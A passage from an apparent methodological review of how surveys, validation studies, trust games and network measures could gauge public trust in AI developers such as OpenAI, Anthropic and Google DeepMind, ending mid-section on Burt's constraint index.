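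None of these polls reports whether people trust developers to tell regulators the truth, although oversight depends more on such honesty than on the quality of a chatbot's answers. The closest result is again from Laughlin, where only 13% agreed that AI companies were upfront about the limitations and risks of their products. The statement didn't specify whom the companies were upfront with.

### Companies, products and leaders

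Pew's phrase "U.S. companies" covers far more than frontier developers. It includes banks that use AI to screen loan applications and supermarkets that use it to order milk. A respondent with a low opinion of either could answer "none" without thinking of OpenAI.

Questions about AI itself measure trust in developers even less directly. In Laughlin's May survey, 37% of Americans trusted AI a lot or some. A February poll by YouGov (2026) with *The Economist* found that 35% trusted it a fair amount or more. Both figures are more than twice the 15% who trusted AI companies to make decisions about it. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% of people said chatbots and 1% said tech companies. The question invited people to name a technology, but the answers suggest that few people think of the developers when a pollster says "AI".

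Named brands score higher on trust than the industry as a whole. The next table gives Morning Consult's results for four brands in March and April 2026, in per cent, with net trust calculated from the rounded figures.

| Brand | A lot | Some | Not much | Not at all | Don't know | Net trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 17 | 21 | 8 | 7 | 47 | +23 |
| OpenAI | 13 | 19 | 11 | 12 | 44 | +9 |
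| Meta AI | 17 | 21 | 13 | 17 | 32 | +8 |
| Anthropic | 7 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 73 | +8 |

Americans rate AI companies at −14 on trust but OpenAI at +9. The wording of the questions must explain part of the gap. The phrase "to do the right thing" is vague and a little flattering, and for a familiar brand it may mean only that the product works and the bills are correct. Which brand a poll names also changes who gives an opinion. Nearly three-quarters of adults had no opinion of Anthropic, and those who did probably include a large share of its users. Everyone can have a view of "AI companies", including people who couldn't name one and whose view comes from news about layoffs or deepfakes.

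A company and its product get different scores. ChatGPT's net trust in the United States was +18, twice that of its maker, OpenAI. Gemini is also a product, so its +23 partly reflects opinions of the chatbot and perhaps partly opinions of Google. A regulator can't infer public trust in Google DeepMind from that score.

In another part of Laughlin's survey, people marked the statements about AI companies that they agreed with. Only 12% agreed that the companies' leaders were "generally credible and trustworthy", and only 28% agreed with a statement, from a similar list of negative ones, that untrustworthy people run the companies. At least 60% therefore agreed with neither, so the 12% mostly reflects how few Americans have a firm opinion of these executives. YouGov asks people to rate leaders directly, which is a better way to measure opinions of them. But the answers could reflect one famous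 founder, and a company can replace its chief executive without changing how it tests its models.

### Middle answers and missing opinions

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys about AI in general. Pew asked whether the growing use of AI made people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Of those surveyed, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both. Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 55% said harm and 34% said good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones nearly six to one in Pew's survey, but only about three to two in Quinnipiac's. Roser found more negative than positive answers in all five surveys, though the wording affected the size of the gap.

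A quarter of respondents chose "some", the middle answer in Pew's question about companies, and Pew left them out of the 59% it reported as unconfident. Morning Consult, which asked about AI itself, reported that nearly two-thirds of Americans distrust AI, but it included the 27% who said they trust it "a little". Under Pew's approach, or a literal reading of the answers, only the 36% who don't trust AI at all would clearly count as distrusting it.

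The format of a question can affect the answers even when its subject stays the same. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which gathers surveys from many countries, reports that 44% of Americans told Pew in spring 2025 that they trusted their government to regulate AI effectively. In an Ipsos survey from the same spring, 31% trusted it to regulate AI responsibly. When Pew asked in February 2026 how much confidence people had in the government to regulate AI, 25% answered "some" or more. A change in opinion over time is unlikely to explain the gap between Pew's 44% and 25%, because only 29% had expressed that much confidence in August 2024, before the 2025 surveys.

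Net trust scores don't show how many people have no view. AI companies would score −14 if 43% of people trusted them and 57% didn't, but also if 13% trusted them, 27% didn't and 60% had no view. One scandal or one good year could shift opinion either way in the second case, more easily than if everyone had already made up their mind.

Including or excluding "don't know" answers can change a result just as much. Among all adults, 17% trusted Anthropic a lot or some, compared with about 65% of adults with an opinion. Laughlin's report also ranks brands by distrust among people who have heard of them. In that group, 37% distrusted Elon Musk's company xAI, compared with 11% of all adults.

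Anthropic's survey includes undecided people in the total, so its finding that 15% trust AI companies doesn't mean that the other 85% distrust them. If a quarter of respondents had no view, for example, 20% of those with a view would trust the companies. Annenberg counts the same way and publishes the undecided share for every question, so readers can see how much it affects the results. In its spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead in regulating AI, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% weren't sure. Among those who chose one or the other, 78% chose the federal government.

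For governance, it is safer to keep undecided people in the total and report them separately. A lab that few people have heard of has neither earned nor lost the public's trust, even if its customers like it.

### Who answered

Pew and Annenberg use probability samples, in which people are selected at random from the population. YouGov's online panel is opt-in, so anyone can join. Roser left opt-in polls out of his comparison because they can give badly biased results. He cites one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

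Random recruitment is slow and expensive. Park (2026) describes Pew's method in *Methodology*. Pew draws addresses at random from a postal file that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, then sends a letter and a small payment in advance. It invites the adult in each household with the next birthday, so that it doesn't only recruit people who like surveys. In October 2026, 88% of the panel members it contacted answered, but the response rate was only 3% after accounting for everyone who had declined to join the panel or had since dropped out. With so many people missing, the sample doesn't perfectly represent the country, so Pew relies on weighting to correct it. The advantage of random recruitment is that people can't volunteer because the subject interests them or they want the reward.

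Anthropic's survey was ten times the size of Pew's, and its stated margin of error is 0.6 percentage points. That margin covers only random sampling error. If people who join online panels are four points more trusting of technology than everyone else, the estimate will be four points too high whether the sample has 1,000 people or a million. Anthropic set quotas and weights for age, gender, education, race and state, which corrects for an excess of graduates but not of people who enjoy being online. It also didn't weight by income, which seems to matter. In Laughlin's survey, adults earning at least $100,000 gave AI companies a net score of +11, and those earning under $50,000 gave them −22.

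Careless answers can also distort the results of paid online panels, especially low figures. If 10% of respondents click at random and half of their clicks land on "trust", a result of 15% would mean that 11% of attentive respondents trusted AI companies. A result of 43% for experts would mean 42%.

The order of Anthropic's ranking is more believable than the exact figures. Independent experts lead AI companies by 28 points. Sampling bias alone could explain that lead only if the panel attracted people who are unusually fond of experts or unusually hostile to companies, and there is no sign of either. Navigator's respondents also put experts far ahead. But a modest bias could close the four-point gap between AI companies (15%) and state and local government (19%).

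### Who paid

Anthropic, itself a frontier developer, may benefit from its finding that people don't trust AI companies to decide alone. The finding supports the company's own policy proposals, which the announcement also mentions and which include compulsory independent safety tests. The result was unflattering to the industry, so it is hard to suspect Anthropic of choosing a question that would make it look good. However, the announcement gives a figure only for AI companies as a group, not for Anthropic.

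The AI Index reports one result from a survey that Google, another developer, ran with Ipsos in more than 20 countries. Asked what mattered more, 58% of people chose advances in science, medicine and other fields through AI innovation, and 41% chose using regulation to protect industries that AI might affect. Regulation might have been the more popular choice if the question had set faster innovation against protecting children.

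The other pollsters also have interests, though weaker ones. Morning Consult sells brand tracking to companies and advertises the service in its report, where it warns that distrust threatens the AI industry. Navigator publishes advice on political messages alongside its polls. Pew takes no policy positions and gets most of its money from its parent, the Pew Charitable Trusts, as Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026) note in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*. Annenberg is part of the University of Pennsylvania. Pew and Annenberg also publish their full questions and answers. This is a better safeguard than a neutral sponsor because readers can judge the wording themselves.

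### Other countries

International surveys provide even less information about trust in developers. The Ipsos survey in the AI Index covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in spring 2025. In it, 48% trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. Like Pew's wording, this covers any company that holds customer data and uses an AI tool. An average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore.

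The nearest thing to a worldwide figure for trust in a lab is Morning Consult's net trust score for ChatGPT in 28 countries. It ranged from +3 in Canada to +80 in Nigeria, with the United States at +18. Differences between the samples may explain some of that range. According to the AI Index, another online survey reached an unusually urban and educated group in Nigeria, and the same could be true here. The score also measures trust in a product, so it doesn't show whether people who find ChatGPT useful trust OpenAI's safety testing.

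### The General Social Survey's questions

NORC has run the General Social Survey, the main long-running survey of American social attitudes, since 1972. Pollsters might borrow two of its questions. One is whether most people can be trusted, the usual measure of generalized trust. The other lists institutions, including major companies, banks, the press and Congress, and respondents say whether they have a great deal of confidence, only some, or hardly any in "the people running these institutions".

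The "most people" question does not suit AI developers. "Most" makes sense for millions of strangers whom the respondent can't tell apart, but there are only a few frontier developers and their reputations differ. The alternative answer, that you can't be too careful, also fits poorly. Being careful is a reasonable way to deal with strangers, but a person can think a lab is honest and still be careful about what she types into its chatbot. About half of American adults don't use chatbots at all, so they have no dealings with the labs that would call for care.

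Pollsters can use the existing survey questions about confidence in institutions for AI developers if they make three changes. They should name the developers, because people asked about "major companies" may think of oil firms and airlines. They should name a task, because the 2026 polls show that whether companies rank above or below the government can depend on the task. And they should offer "I haven't heard enough to say" as an answer and report how many people choose it. For example, they might ask how much confidence people have in OpenAI to hold back a new model that fails its safety tests. They could then ask the same question about Anthropic, Google DeepMind, a government inspector and an independent institute to get comparable figures. Questions about the people in charge should be separate, because opinions of a founder and of a company can differ.

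To measure trust in individual AI developers, Pew's question would need only the companies' names, since it specifies a task and offers a "not sure" option. Morning Consult's brand question names the companies but would need a task. Anthropic's list of institutions includes the task but would need published wording and a lab-by-lab breakdown. Navigator's pick-three format is unsuitable for measuring how much people trust developers because it forces a ranking, and a lab that people trust little could reach the top three if they trusted the other options even less.

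## Validation studies: whether the answers measure trust in developers

Even when a survey question names a company and a task, the answers can measure something other than trust in the company to do that task. A respondent asked whether she trusts OpenAI to hold back an unsafe model may answer based on how well ChatGPT planned her holiday. Validation is the work of finding out what answers measure. Researchers have spent decades validating the standard question about trust in strangers, and they have recently begun to validate questions about trust in chatbots.

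### How researchers check a trust question

Reliability is consistency. When a survey has several questions on one subject, researchers check whether people's answers to them rise and fall together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha. If k is the number of questions and r is the average correlation between them, then roughly:

α = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three questions with an average correlation of 0.5 have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.75, and researchers usually want at least 0.7. Many polls ask only one question about AI companies, which rules out calculating alpha, so the main remaining way to check reliability is to ask the same people again. A reliable set of questions can still measure the wrong thing. Five questions about how clever a chatbot is might have an excellent alpha without measuring whether people trust its maker to keep promises.

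Factor analysis groups questions whose answers move together. Each group presumably reflects one underlying attitude, called a factor. *Spheres of Trust*, which used data from the German Socio-Economic Panel, found one factor for trust in people close to the respondent and another for trust in people in general. A survey might ask three questions about a lab's products and three about its honesty with regulators. If all six form one factor, respondents probably have a single overall impression of the lab, and the questions about honesty add little.

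Measurement invariance means that a set of questions measures the same thing in the same way in different groups or at different times. To test it, researchers assume that each answer follows this equation:

answer = τ + λ × trust + error

Here "trust" is the person's underlying attitude, which nobody can observe directly. The loading, λ, is how much the expected answer changes when trust rises by one unit, and the intercept, τ, is the expected answer when trust is zero.

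Configural invariance, the weakest level, requires only that the same questions belong together in every group. It fails if Americans treat data protection and safety testing as one subject and Germans treat them as two. Metric invariance also requires λ to be equal, so that an extra unit of trust changes the answer by the same amount in every group. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether trust predicts chatbot use more strongly among young people. Scalar invariance requires τ to be equal too, so that people with the same trust give the same answer on average, whichever group they belong to.

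Comparing group averages requires scalar invariance. Suppose chatbot users and non-users trust a lab equally, but users choose answers one point higher because they are more comfortable with the subject. The survey would then show a one-point gap in trust that doesn't exist. Headlines about trust in AI usually compare averages between countries, parties or years, and researchers can't test for scalar invariance with a single question.

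The last check is whether answers predict behaviour. If people who say they trust a company treat it exactly as other people do, the question may be measuring politeness or mood.

### Whom people have in mind

The standard question doesn't specify who "most people" are. Delhey, Newton and Welzel (2011), in *How General Is Trust in "Most People"?*, worked out whom respondents meant. They used the World Values Survey, in which people in 51 countries answered the standard question and also said how much they trusted the six groups that Newton and Zmerli used. Three of these groups were near, such as family and neighbours, and three were distant, such as people of another religion.

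The researchers related answers to the standard question to trust in the near groups and trust in the distant ones, country by country. In its simplest form, the regression is:

M = a + b₁ × near + b₂ × distant + error

M is the answer about "most people", and the regression finds the values of a, b₁ and b₂ that predict it best. b₂ is the difference in M between people who are one point apart in their trust of distant groups but equal in their trust of near ones. If b₂ is larger than b₁, respondents in that country mostly have outsiders in mind when they hear "most people", and if b₁ is larger, mostly people they know.

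In two invented countries, half the population answers the standard question by saying that most people can be trusted. In the first country, b₁ is 0.05 and b₂ is 0.30, while in the second, b₁ is 0.25 and b₂ is 0.10, so the second country's answers mostly reflect trust in friends and neighbours. To account for such differences, Delhey, Newton and Welzel adjusted each country's trust score for its estimated radius of trust.

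In 41 of the 51 countries, "most people" mainly meant outsiders, so the standard question measures generalized trust fairly well there. The radius of trust, or how wide a circle of people respondents had in mind, was much narrower in Confucian countries and wider in rich ones. Adjusting for this changed some countries' rankings dramatically. Delhey told a reporter for The Local's *Survey* (2011) that the adjusted ranking was the first international one that was "really comparable across countries and across cultures".

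André van Hoorn questioned the method in 2014, arguing that the radius of trust and the level of trust are distinct and need separate treatment. Delhey, Newton and Welzel replied the same year in *The Radius of Trust Problem Remains Resolved*. A thesis, *Determinants of the Trust Radius* (2022), applied the method to three rounds of the survey in 65 countries to see whether corruption, terrorism or prosperity changed the radius. The results were inconclusive and added to criticism of using the method over time. It seems safer for comparing groups at one moment than for following a trend.

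A regression also shows only whose trustworthiness predicts the answer, not necessarily whom the respondent pictured. *But who are those "most people" that can be trusted?* (2013) checked the radius another way, by comparing trust with tolerance in 29 European societies. People who said that most people can be trusted were more accepting of cultural minorities than other respondents, but not much more tolerant of political extremists, which suggests that many of them left some groups out of "most people."

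### The same method for AI companies

The phrase "AI companies" is as vague as "most people". A respondent might think of OpenAI, Amazon, business in general or the chatbot on her phone. Delhey's method could help separate these possibilities. The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose a survey asks people to rate their trust in AI companies from 0 to 10, and then their trust in big technology firms, business in general, the government and the chatbot they use most. The regression would be:

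AI companies = a + b₁ × big tech + b₂ × business + b₃ × government + b₄ × own chatbot + error

Non-users have no chatbot to rate, so the researcher would have to analyse them separately. The table shows what the coefficients might look like if both groups gave AI companies an average of 4 out of 10.

| Group | Big tech | Business | Government | Own chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily chatbot users | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
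| Non-users | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.15 | – |

In this example, a daily user who trusts her chatbot one point more than another user does will trust AI companies half a point more, if their other ratings are equal. Daily users' answers about AI companies largely reflect their opinion of the chatbot, while non-users' answers mostly reflect their opinion of big technology firms. The two groups have the same average, but a regulator who treated it as one attitude would be wrong about both. If a popular chatbot got worse, users' trust in AI companies might fall even if the companies behaved no differently.

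The four ratings would overlap a good deal, since people who trust big technology firms often trust business too. With a small sample, the regression couldn't reliably separate their contributions. Trust in the company could also cause trust in its chatbot, rather than the other way around. Adding ratings of named labs would make the method more useful. If trust in OpenAI predicted the answer about "AI companies" much better than trust in Anthropic or Google DeepMind did, the general question would mostly measure trust in OpenAI.

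A researcher could also ask people what came to mind when they answered a question. Landesvatter and Bauer (2024), in *How valid are trust survey measures?*, used this technique, called open-ended probing, to examine established trust questions. It is easy to add to a survey, but respondents may give neater reasons afterwards than the ones they had when answering.

People have very different things in mind when they hear "AI". In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like …" and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They grouped most of the answers under 20 metaphors, including a tool, a brain, a god and a thief. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human they made AI seem, explained about 21% of the variation in trust in AI. People who compared AI to a thief trusted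 it less. They may well have been complaining about the companies, since companies decide whether to take artists' work.

### Scales that measure trust in the tool

A review by Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, covered 251 studies of public attitudes. "Trust" was by far the most common of the attitude words the reviewers counted, averaging more than 100 uses per paper, although only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. The word could mean trust in a system's reliability, in institutions, in developers or in a chatbot that people treat as a person.

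The most detailed attempt to resolve this is *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers began with 14 statements about chatbots and similar tools, tested them on 127 people, and then refined them using interviews with 68 students and teachers at a high school. In December 2025 they put the statements to an online panel and kept 934 usable responses. They used about half of these to find the factors underlying the answers and the other half to test whether the same factors appeared again.

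The ten remaining statements fall into three groups, which cover whether the tools work well, whether they seem caring and socially skilled, and whether respondents would trust them more if they explained themselves or gave sources. Alpha ranged from 0.73 to 0.87 across the groups. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect, the three-factor model scored 0.97 and a model with a single trust factor scored 0.77.

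The statements that Lai and colleagues dropped include two about integrity, meaning truthfulness and not deceiving people. These didn't form a separate factor because answers to them correlated mainly with answers about competence. People seem to treat honesty as part of whether a chatbot works, but a developer can be competent without being honest.

In the interviews, people raised privacy, copyright and responsibility for harm. Lai and colleagues decided that these concerns were about developers, platforms and regulation, and left them out of the scale. That was reasonable for a measure of trust in a tool, but it means that someone could score high and still be deeply suspicious of the tool's developer. The people interviewed didn't always separate the two. One distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained models on artists' work without permission.

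The transparency statements cause another problem. Each begins "I would trust generative AI tools more if", so someone who doesn't trust the tools at all can agree strongly. The overall score is the average of the three group scores, each from 1 to 5. A respondent who finds chatbots useless and cold but would like to see their sources could score 1, 1 and 5. Another who finds them passable and has no interest in explanations could score 3, 3 and 1. Both would have an overall score of 2.3. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the conditional wording may have prompted a different kind of answer.

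Lai and colleagues also list eight other recent measures of trust in AI. Only one, by Rafikova and Voronin, has a component called institutional credibility. Lai's team left measurement invariance for future research, so their scale is not yet suitable for ranking countries or age groups, even on trust in tools.

### Where the maker and the government come in

Huang, Jia and Pan (2026), in *Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage*, surveyed 405 people in mainland China who had recently used both Chinese and foreign AI products. On a five-point scale, respondents rated the Chinese model DeepSeek slightly higher than ChatGPT for competence and reliability (3.58 against 3.50). The gap was wider for emotional trust, such as being willing to share feelings and creative ideas (3.44 against 3.18).

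Much of DeepSeek's lead came from people who trusted the government's handling of AI. The next table gives the average ratings that Huang and colleagues estimated for people with low and high levels of this trust.

| Trust in government on AI | Competence: DeepSeek | Competence: ChatGPT | Emotional: DeepSeek | Emotional: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 3.36 | 3.38 | 3.20 | 3.11 |
| High | 3.81 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.25 |

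A rating of a chatbot can partly be a rating of the state that regulates it. The survey can't separate ratings of the tool from ratings of its maker, because both are called DeepSeek. Respondents were mostly young students who had gone to some trouble to use a foreign model, so they may not resemble other Chinese users.

A comparison of Denmark and Romania seems to point the other way. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) compares these countries because they had the EU's highest and lowest use of generative AI. In 2025, 48% of Danes and 18% of Romanians had used it in the previous three months. Danes also trusted their institutions far more: 67% tended to trust their parliament, against 25% of Romanians. Yet Romanians trusted AI at least as much, averaging 4.1 on a seven-point scale against 3.8 in Denmark.

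Reading the 0.3 gap as a difference in trust assumes scalar invariance, meaning that equally trusting Romanians and Danes would give the same scores. Romanians might instead pick higher numbers for the same degree of trust, even though both countries answered identical questions. The samples also differed in education, as 56% of the Romanians had degrees, compared with 45% of the Danes. The safer conclusion is that Denmark's large lead in political trust didn't produce a similar lead in trust in AI, and it would be rash to conclude that Romanians trust AI more.

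The trust scores came from a worldwide study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which also modelled what predicts trust in AI. Lucau and colleagues report that confidence in how AI is governed was by far the strongest predictor, with a coefficient of 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits, 0.11 for knowledge and training, and −0.08 for concern about risks. This may reconcile the Chinese and European results, because Huang and colleagues asked about the government's handling of AI specifically, whereas the European figures on parliaments and courts covered politics in general.

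The KPMG and Melbourne predictor combines confidence in the organisations that develop AI with the belief that laws and safeguards are adequate. Someone who trusts the labs but thinks the law is weak could get the same score as someone who distrusts the labs and relies on strict rules to control them, although they would want opposite things from a regulator. The model is good evidence that trust in AI depends on more than the product, but it doesn't isolate trust in developers. Causation could also run the other way, if people who already like AI assume that someone is overseeing it.

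### Trust games

Economists have tested trust questions by observing how people handle money in experiments. In the standard trust game, one player receives some money and may send any part of it to another player. The experimenter multiplies the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return. Economists treat the amount sent as a measure of trust and the share returned as a measure of trustworthiness.

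Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000), in *Measuring Trust*, surveyed Harvard undergraduates and had 196 of them play a trust game a few weeks later. Each sender had $15, and the experimenters doubled any money sent to the partner. A sender who gave $4 and got $1 back finished with $12, while the partner kept $7. The average sender gave $12.41, and 71% gave everything.

Students who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than those who had said you can't be too careful. The standard error was about a dollar, so the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from $1.80 less to $2.20 more. So many students sent the maximum that there was also little variation to explain. Even so, ten of the twelve attitude measures in the survey did not predict how much people sent.

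The two questions that predicted how much students sent were both about strangers, and they did so only when the partners were in fact strangers. Students who disagreed with the statement "you can't trust strangers anymore" sent $2.21 more. Students who had often lent money or possessions, or left their doors unlocked, also sent more. The standard attitude questions instead predicted trustworthiness, as students who gave trusting answers returned more.

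Ernst Fehr and colleagues in Germany, and Charles Bellemare and Sabine Kröger in the Netherlands, later got different results using large samples of households instead of students. They found that other survey measures of trust did predict how much people sent, but not how trustworthy they were. Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales (2013), in *Understanding Trust*, suggested that the findings conflict because the amount sent depends partly on what the sender expects to get back, but also on how generous she is and how much she dislikes risk.

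They tested this with 502 business students in Chicago. Each student began with $50 and chose how much to send to another player, who received three times that amount and decided how much to return. Everyone played both sender and receiver, and also predicted how much the other player would return for each possible amount. Answers to the standard question tracked those predictions when the amounts were large, so the question measures beliefs about other people better than the game does. The students also assumed that others would behave much as they would themselves, which could explain why people who gave trusting answers at Harvard had also behaved in a more trustworthy way.

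In the Chicago survey, the researchers measured trust in an organisation by asking students how confident they were that the university would run a fair lottery for a desirable apartment. About 87% had quite a lot or a great deal of confidence, while only 54% of the same students said that most people can be trusted. The two answers correlated, but the level of one would have been a poor estimate of the level of the other.

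Lin and Gelfand argue in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?* that both the game and the standard question favour a Western kind of trust, in which people give a stranger the benefit of the doubt. Elsewhere, trust may depend more on lasting relationships and mutual obligation. Their objection matters for AI companies because a lab isn't an anonymous stranger in any country.

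### A trust game with a company

A direct version of the game would give each participant $10 to keep or send to a named lab. The researchers would triple the amount sent, and the lab would decide how much to return. This would be a poor test of trust because a company with billions in revenue would gain little by keeping $30 and has good reason to look generous when researchers are watching. A participant who understood this might send everything to a lab she distrusts, while another might send nothing because she resents the company, even though she is certain she'd get her money back.

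Conversations would make better stakes than cash. Participants could state the lowest payment they would accept to let a lab store their chatbot conversations for a year, with the lab promising not to use them for training. A computer would draw a random offer. If the offer was at least as high as a participant's price, she would receive that amount and hand over the data. Lying about her price can only hurt her. For example, if she would accept $20 but says $30, she misses out on an offer of $25. Glaeser and colleagues used a similar method to get honest valuations in another experiment.

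The price a respondent asks for her data would depend not only on her trust in the lab but also on how private she is and how much she needs the money. Comparing her prices for two labs would be more useful. If she wants $20 from one lab and $35 from another for the same data and the same promise, her privacy preferences and need for money can't explain the difference.

A forecasting game would follow more directly from Sapienza and colleagues' conclusion that expectations are the best measure of trust. Researchers could ask people for the probability that a lab will publish a promised safety report on time and pay them $10 × (1 − (p − x)²), where p is the forecast and x is 1 if the lab publishes on time and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 70% earns $9.10 if the report is on time and $5.10 if it isn't. On average, people earn most by giving the probability they believe.

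Researchers could also use the forecasting game to check whether trust was well placed, by later comparing the forecasts with what each lab did. The game works only for promises that outsiders can check, and it doesn't require forecasters to make themselves vulnerable to the company. But it would relate more closely to safety decisions than measures based on cash or data, and people who never use chatbots could take part.

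### Why use rises while trust stays low

Developers sometimes have hundreds of millions of users in countries where few people say they trust AI companies. Use can also grow without a rise in trust. Lucau and colleagues cite figures from Denmark's Digital Democracy Centre showing that the share of Danes who use generative AI privately rose from 33% to 62% between October 2023 and December 2025, and the share who use it at work rose from 24% to 56%. The centre's index of trust in AI stayed at 0.41 over the same period.

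This is partly because most uses don't require much trust. Suppose a chatbot saves its user ten minutes when it is right, and she expects it to be right 80% of the time. If she loses 15 minutes when it is wrong, she gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 5 minutes on average, so it makes sense to use it. If she loses an hour when it is wrong, she loses 4 minutes on average and should do the job herself, even though she trusts the chatbot just as much.

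Lai and colleagues interviewed people who behaved much like this. One used AI drafts for unimportant work but checked specialised answers against academic sources. Another had few worries about AI-written fiction but serious doubts about AI-written news. AI use can therefore spread through low-stakes tasks without anyone's opinion improving. Employers may also require people to use AI.

Trust and use are still related among individuals. In Lai's survey, respondents whose trust was one standard deviation higher used AI about 0.3 standard deviations more often on average. This is compatible with the Danish trend, because if the tools become more useful, trusting and distrusting people may both use them more, with trusting people still using them more than distrusting people do. These findings concern trust in the tools rather than in their developers.

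Data sharing seems like better evidence, because giving a company private information makes a person vulnerable to it. But people share most data without deciding to, so sharing may reflect only confidence in Luhmann's sense. Someone who leaves a data setting on may not know it exists. Switching it off takes effort and knowledge, so it is clearer evidence of distrust than leaving it on is of trust.

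A boycott is also a deliberate act, but it may have little to do with vulnerability. A customer might cancel her subscription over the chief executive's politics and still expect the company to protect her data. Researchers would learn more by comparing two labs after a specific event. If 5% of subscribers left a lab in the month after it admitted breaking a promise, and 2% left a similar competitor, the three-point difference would be a rough estimate of the share of subscribers who cared enough about the broken promise to leave. This estimate would still miss people who were never customers and those who lost trust but stayed because the product was better.

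### Which validation methods transfer

Delhey, Newton and Welzel's method can be applied to AI developers if researchers replace its near and distant groups with named labs, other institutions and the respondent's own chatbot, and analyse users and non-users separately. Existing scales of trust in AI tools are unsuitable for measuring trust in developers because their designers deliberately left out much of what matters about a company. A new scale would have to name the developer and restore the questions about integrity. It would also need to pass a test of scalar invariance before researchers used it to compare users with non-users or one country with another.

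The cash trust game doesn't work for AI developers, because a company's reasons for returning the money are so different from a stranger's. Paid forecasts of what a lab will do could replace it. Usage figures don't measure trust in developers, so a lab that cites them as proof of public trust is mostly showing that its product is useful.

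## Network studies: counting ties, groups and go-betweens

Network researchers record whom people know rather than what they believe about a company, and many regard those connections as the real social capital. Their tools might avoid some problems with survey answers, since whether someone has a brother at OpenAI is a matter of fact. But knowing an employee doesn't mean trusting him, let alone his employer. Algan describes personal relationships, the support people get from them, civic engagement and trust as four separate aspects of social capital, so a measure of one may be a poor guide to the others.

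### Asking people whom they know

The oldest of these tools is the name generator. An interviewer asks the respondent to name, for example, the people with whom she discusses personal matters, and then asks about each of them. Van Der Gaag and Snijders (2005), in *The Resource Generator*, list several drawbacks. The interviews are tiring, researchers have combined the answers in so many ways that their findings are hard to compare, and much of the detail is redundant, because one friend who can repair a bicycle is usually enough. The method assumes that ties link individuals who know each other by name, and the usual question picks out the closest ties. So a lab can't appear on anyone's list, and one of its engineers will appear only if the respondent confides in that engineer.

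The sociologist Nan Lin's position generator is quicker. The interviewer reads out a list of occupations and asks whether the respondent knows anyone in each. Researchers usually calculate three scores: the number of occupations the respondent can reach, the prestige of the highest-ranked one, and the prestige gap between the highest and the lowest. Suppose a respondent knows a judge, a nurse and a cleaner, and the prestige scale gives those jobs 80, 55 and 20 points. Her scores are 3, 80 and 60.

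Lin assumed that society is a hierarchy and that a contact's job indicates what they can offer, such as information or influence. These assumptions make more sense for someone looking for work than for someone who needs a babysitter. The choice of occupations also matters. *The effects of specific occupations in position generator measures of social capital* (2015) separated each occupation's contribution to the total and found that a few added only statistical noise.

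Van Der Gaag and Snijders's resource generator is as quick as Lin's tool but covers specific kinds of help. Respondents say whether they know anyone who can repair a car, give legal advice or lend them a large sum of money. A person counts as known if the respondent would remember their name when meeting them by chance in the street and could start a conversation. The researchers asked 1,004 Dutch adults 33 such questions in 1999 and 2000. Of these adults, 87% knew someone who owned a car, 42% knew someone who worked at the town hall, and 32% knew someone with good contacts in the media.

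A contact who has something may not share it, so Van Der Gaag and Snijders also recorded whether each contact was a relative, a friend or an acquaintance, assuming that closer contacts would be more willing to help. They also tested whether the answers formed a single scale, on which people with access to rare resources would nearly always have access to common ones too. The full set of questions scored 0.21 on an index that goes up to 1, below the usual minimum of 0.30 for such a scale. They did find four narrower scales, covering prestige and education, political and financial skills, personal skills, and personal support. They concluded that no single total can represent a person's social capital.

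### Counting memberships

A simpler method is to count the clubs, unions and other groups a person belongs to. This is easy in a survey, though Fukuyama thought it nearly impossible for a whole society. In theory, members meet, get used to cooperating and learn to trust people more widely. Stephany and Braesemann (2017), in *Bonds and Bridges, and Between*, surveyed 634 students in Vienna and found that those who took part in more groups trusted both people close to them and people in general more.

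However, the groups may not have caused the trust. In *Generalized trust through civic engagement?*, Van Ingen and Bekkers used five national panel studies, which survey the same people more than once. People active in civic life were more trusting, most likely because trusting people join in more readily. Any effect of joining was very small and didn't last.

As in Fukuyama's formula, a lab's users don't count as members here. Joining a campaign group about AI would count, but some people join such groups because they are hopeful about the technology and others because they think the companies are reckless.

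### Closure and constraint

James Coleman's idea of closure describes a whole network in which everyone is connected, so nobody can misbehave unnoticed. One of his examples is the rotating credit association, whose members pay into a common fund and take turns receiving it. The first recipient could disappear with the money, but if the members all know each other, she would lose her friends and her reputation. *The Network Structure of Social Capital* (Burt, 2000) quotes Coleman's argument that "reputation cannot arise in an open structure".

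A lab's users form an open structure, since they deal with the company but few deal with each other. Coleman's claim that reputations can't form in an open structure seems too strong here, because newspapers and online forums can give a company a bad reputation among strangers. His other argument was about collective punishment, and it is harder for strangers to punish a company together. Burt reports that closed networks are associated with distrust and character assassination as strongly as with trust, perhaps because gossip of every kind spreads quickly in a tight group.

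Ronald Burt himself is known for the opposite idea, that people gain most by connecting groups that otherwise have little contact. He calls the gap between two such groups a structural hole. Someone who bridges it hears news early and from both sides, and has some control over what each side learns about the other. To measure how far a person lacks such opportunities, Burt devised an index called constraint:

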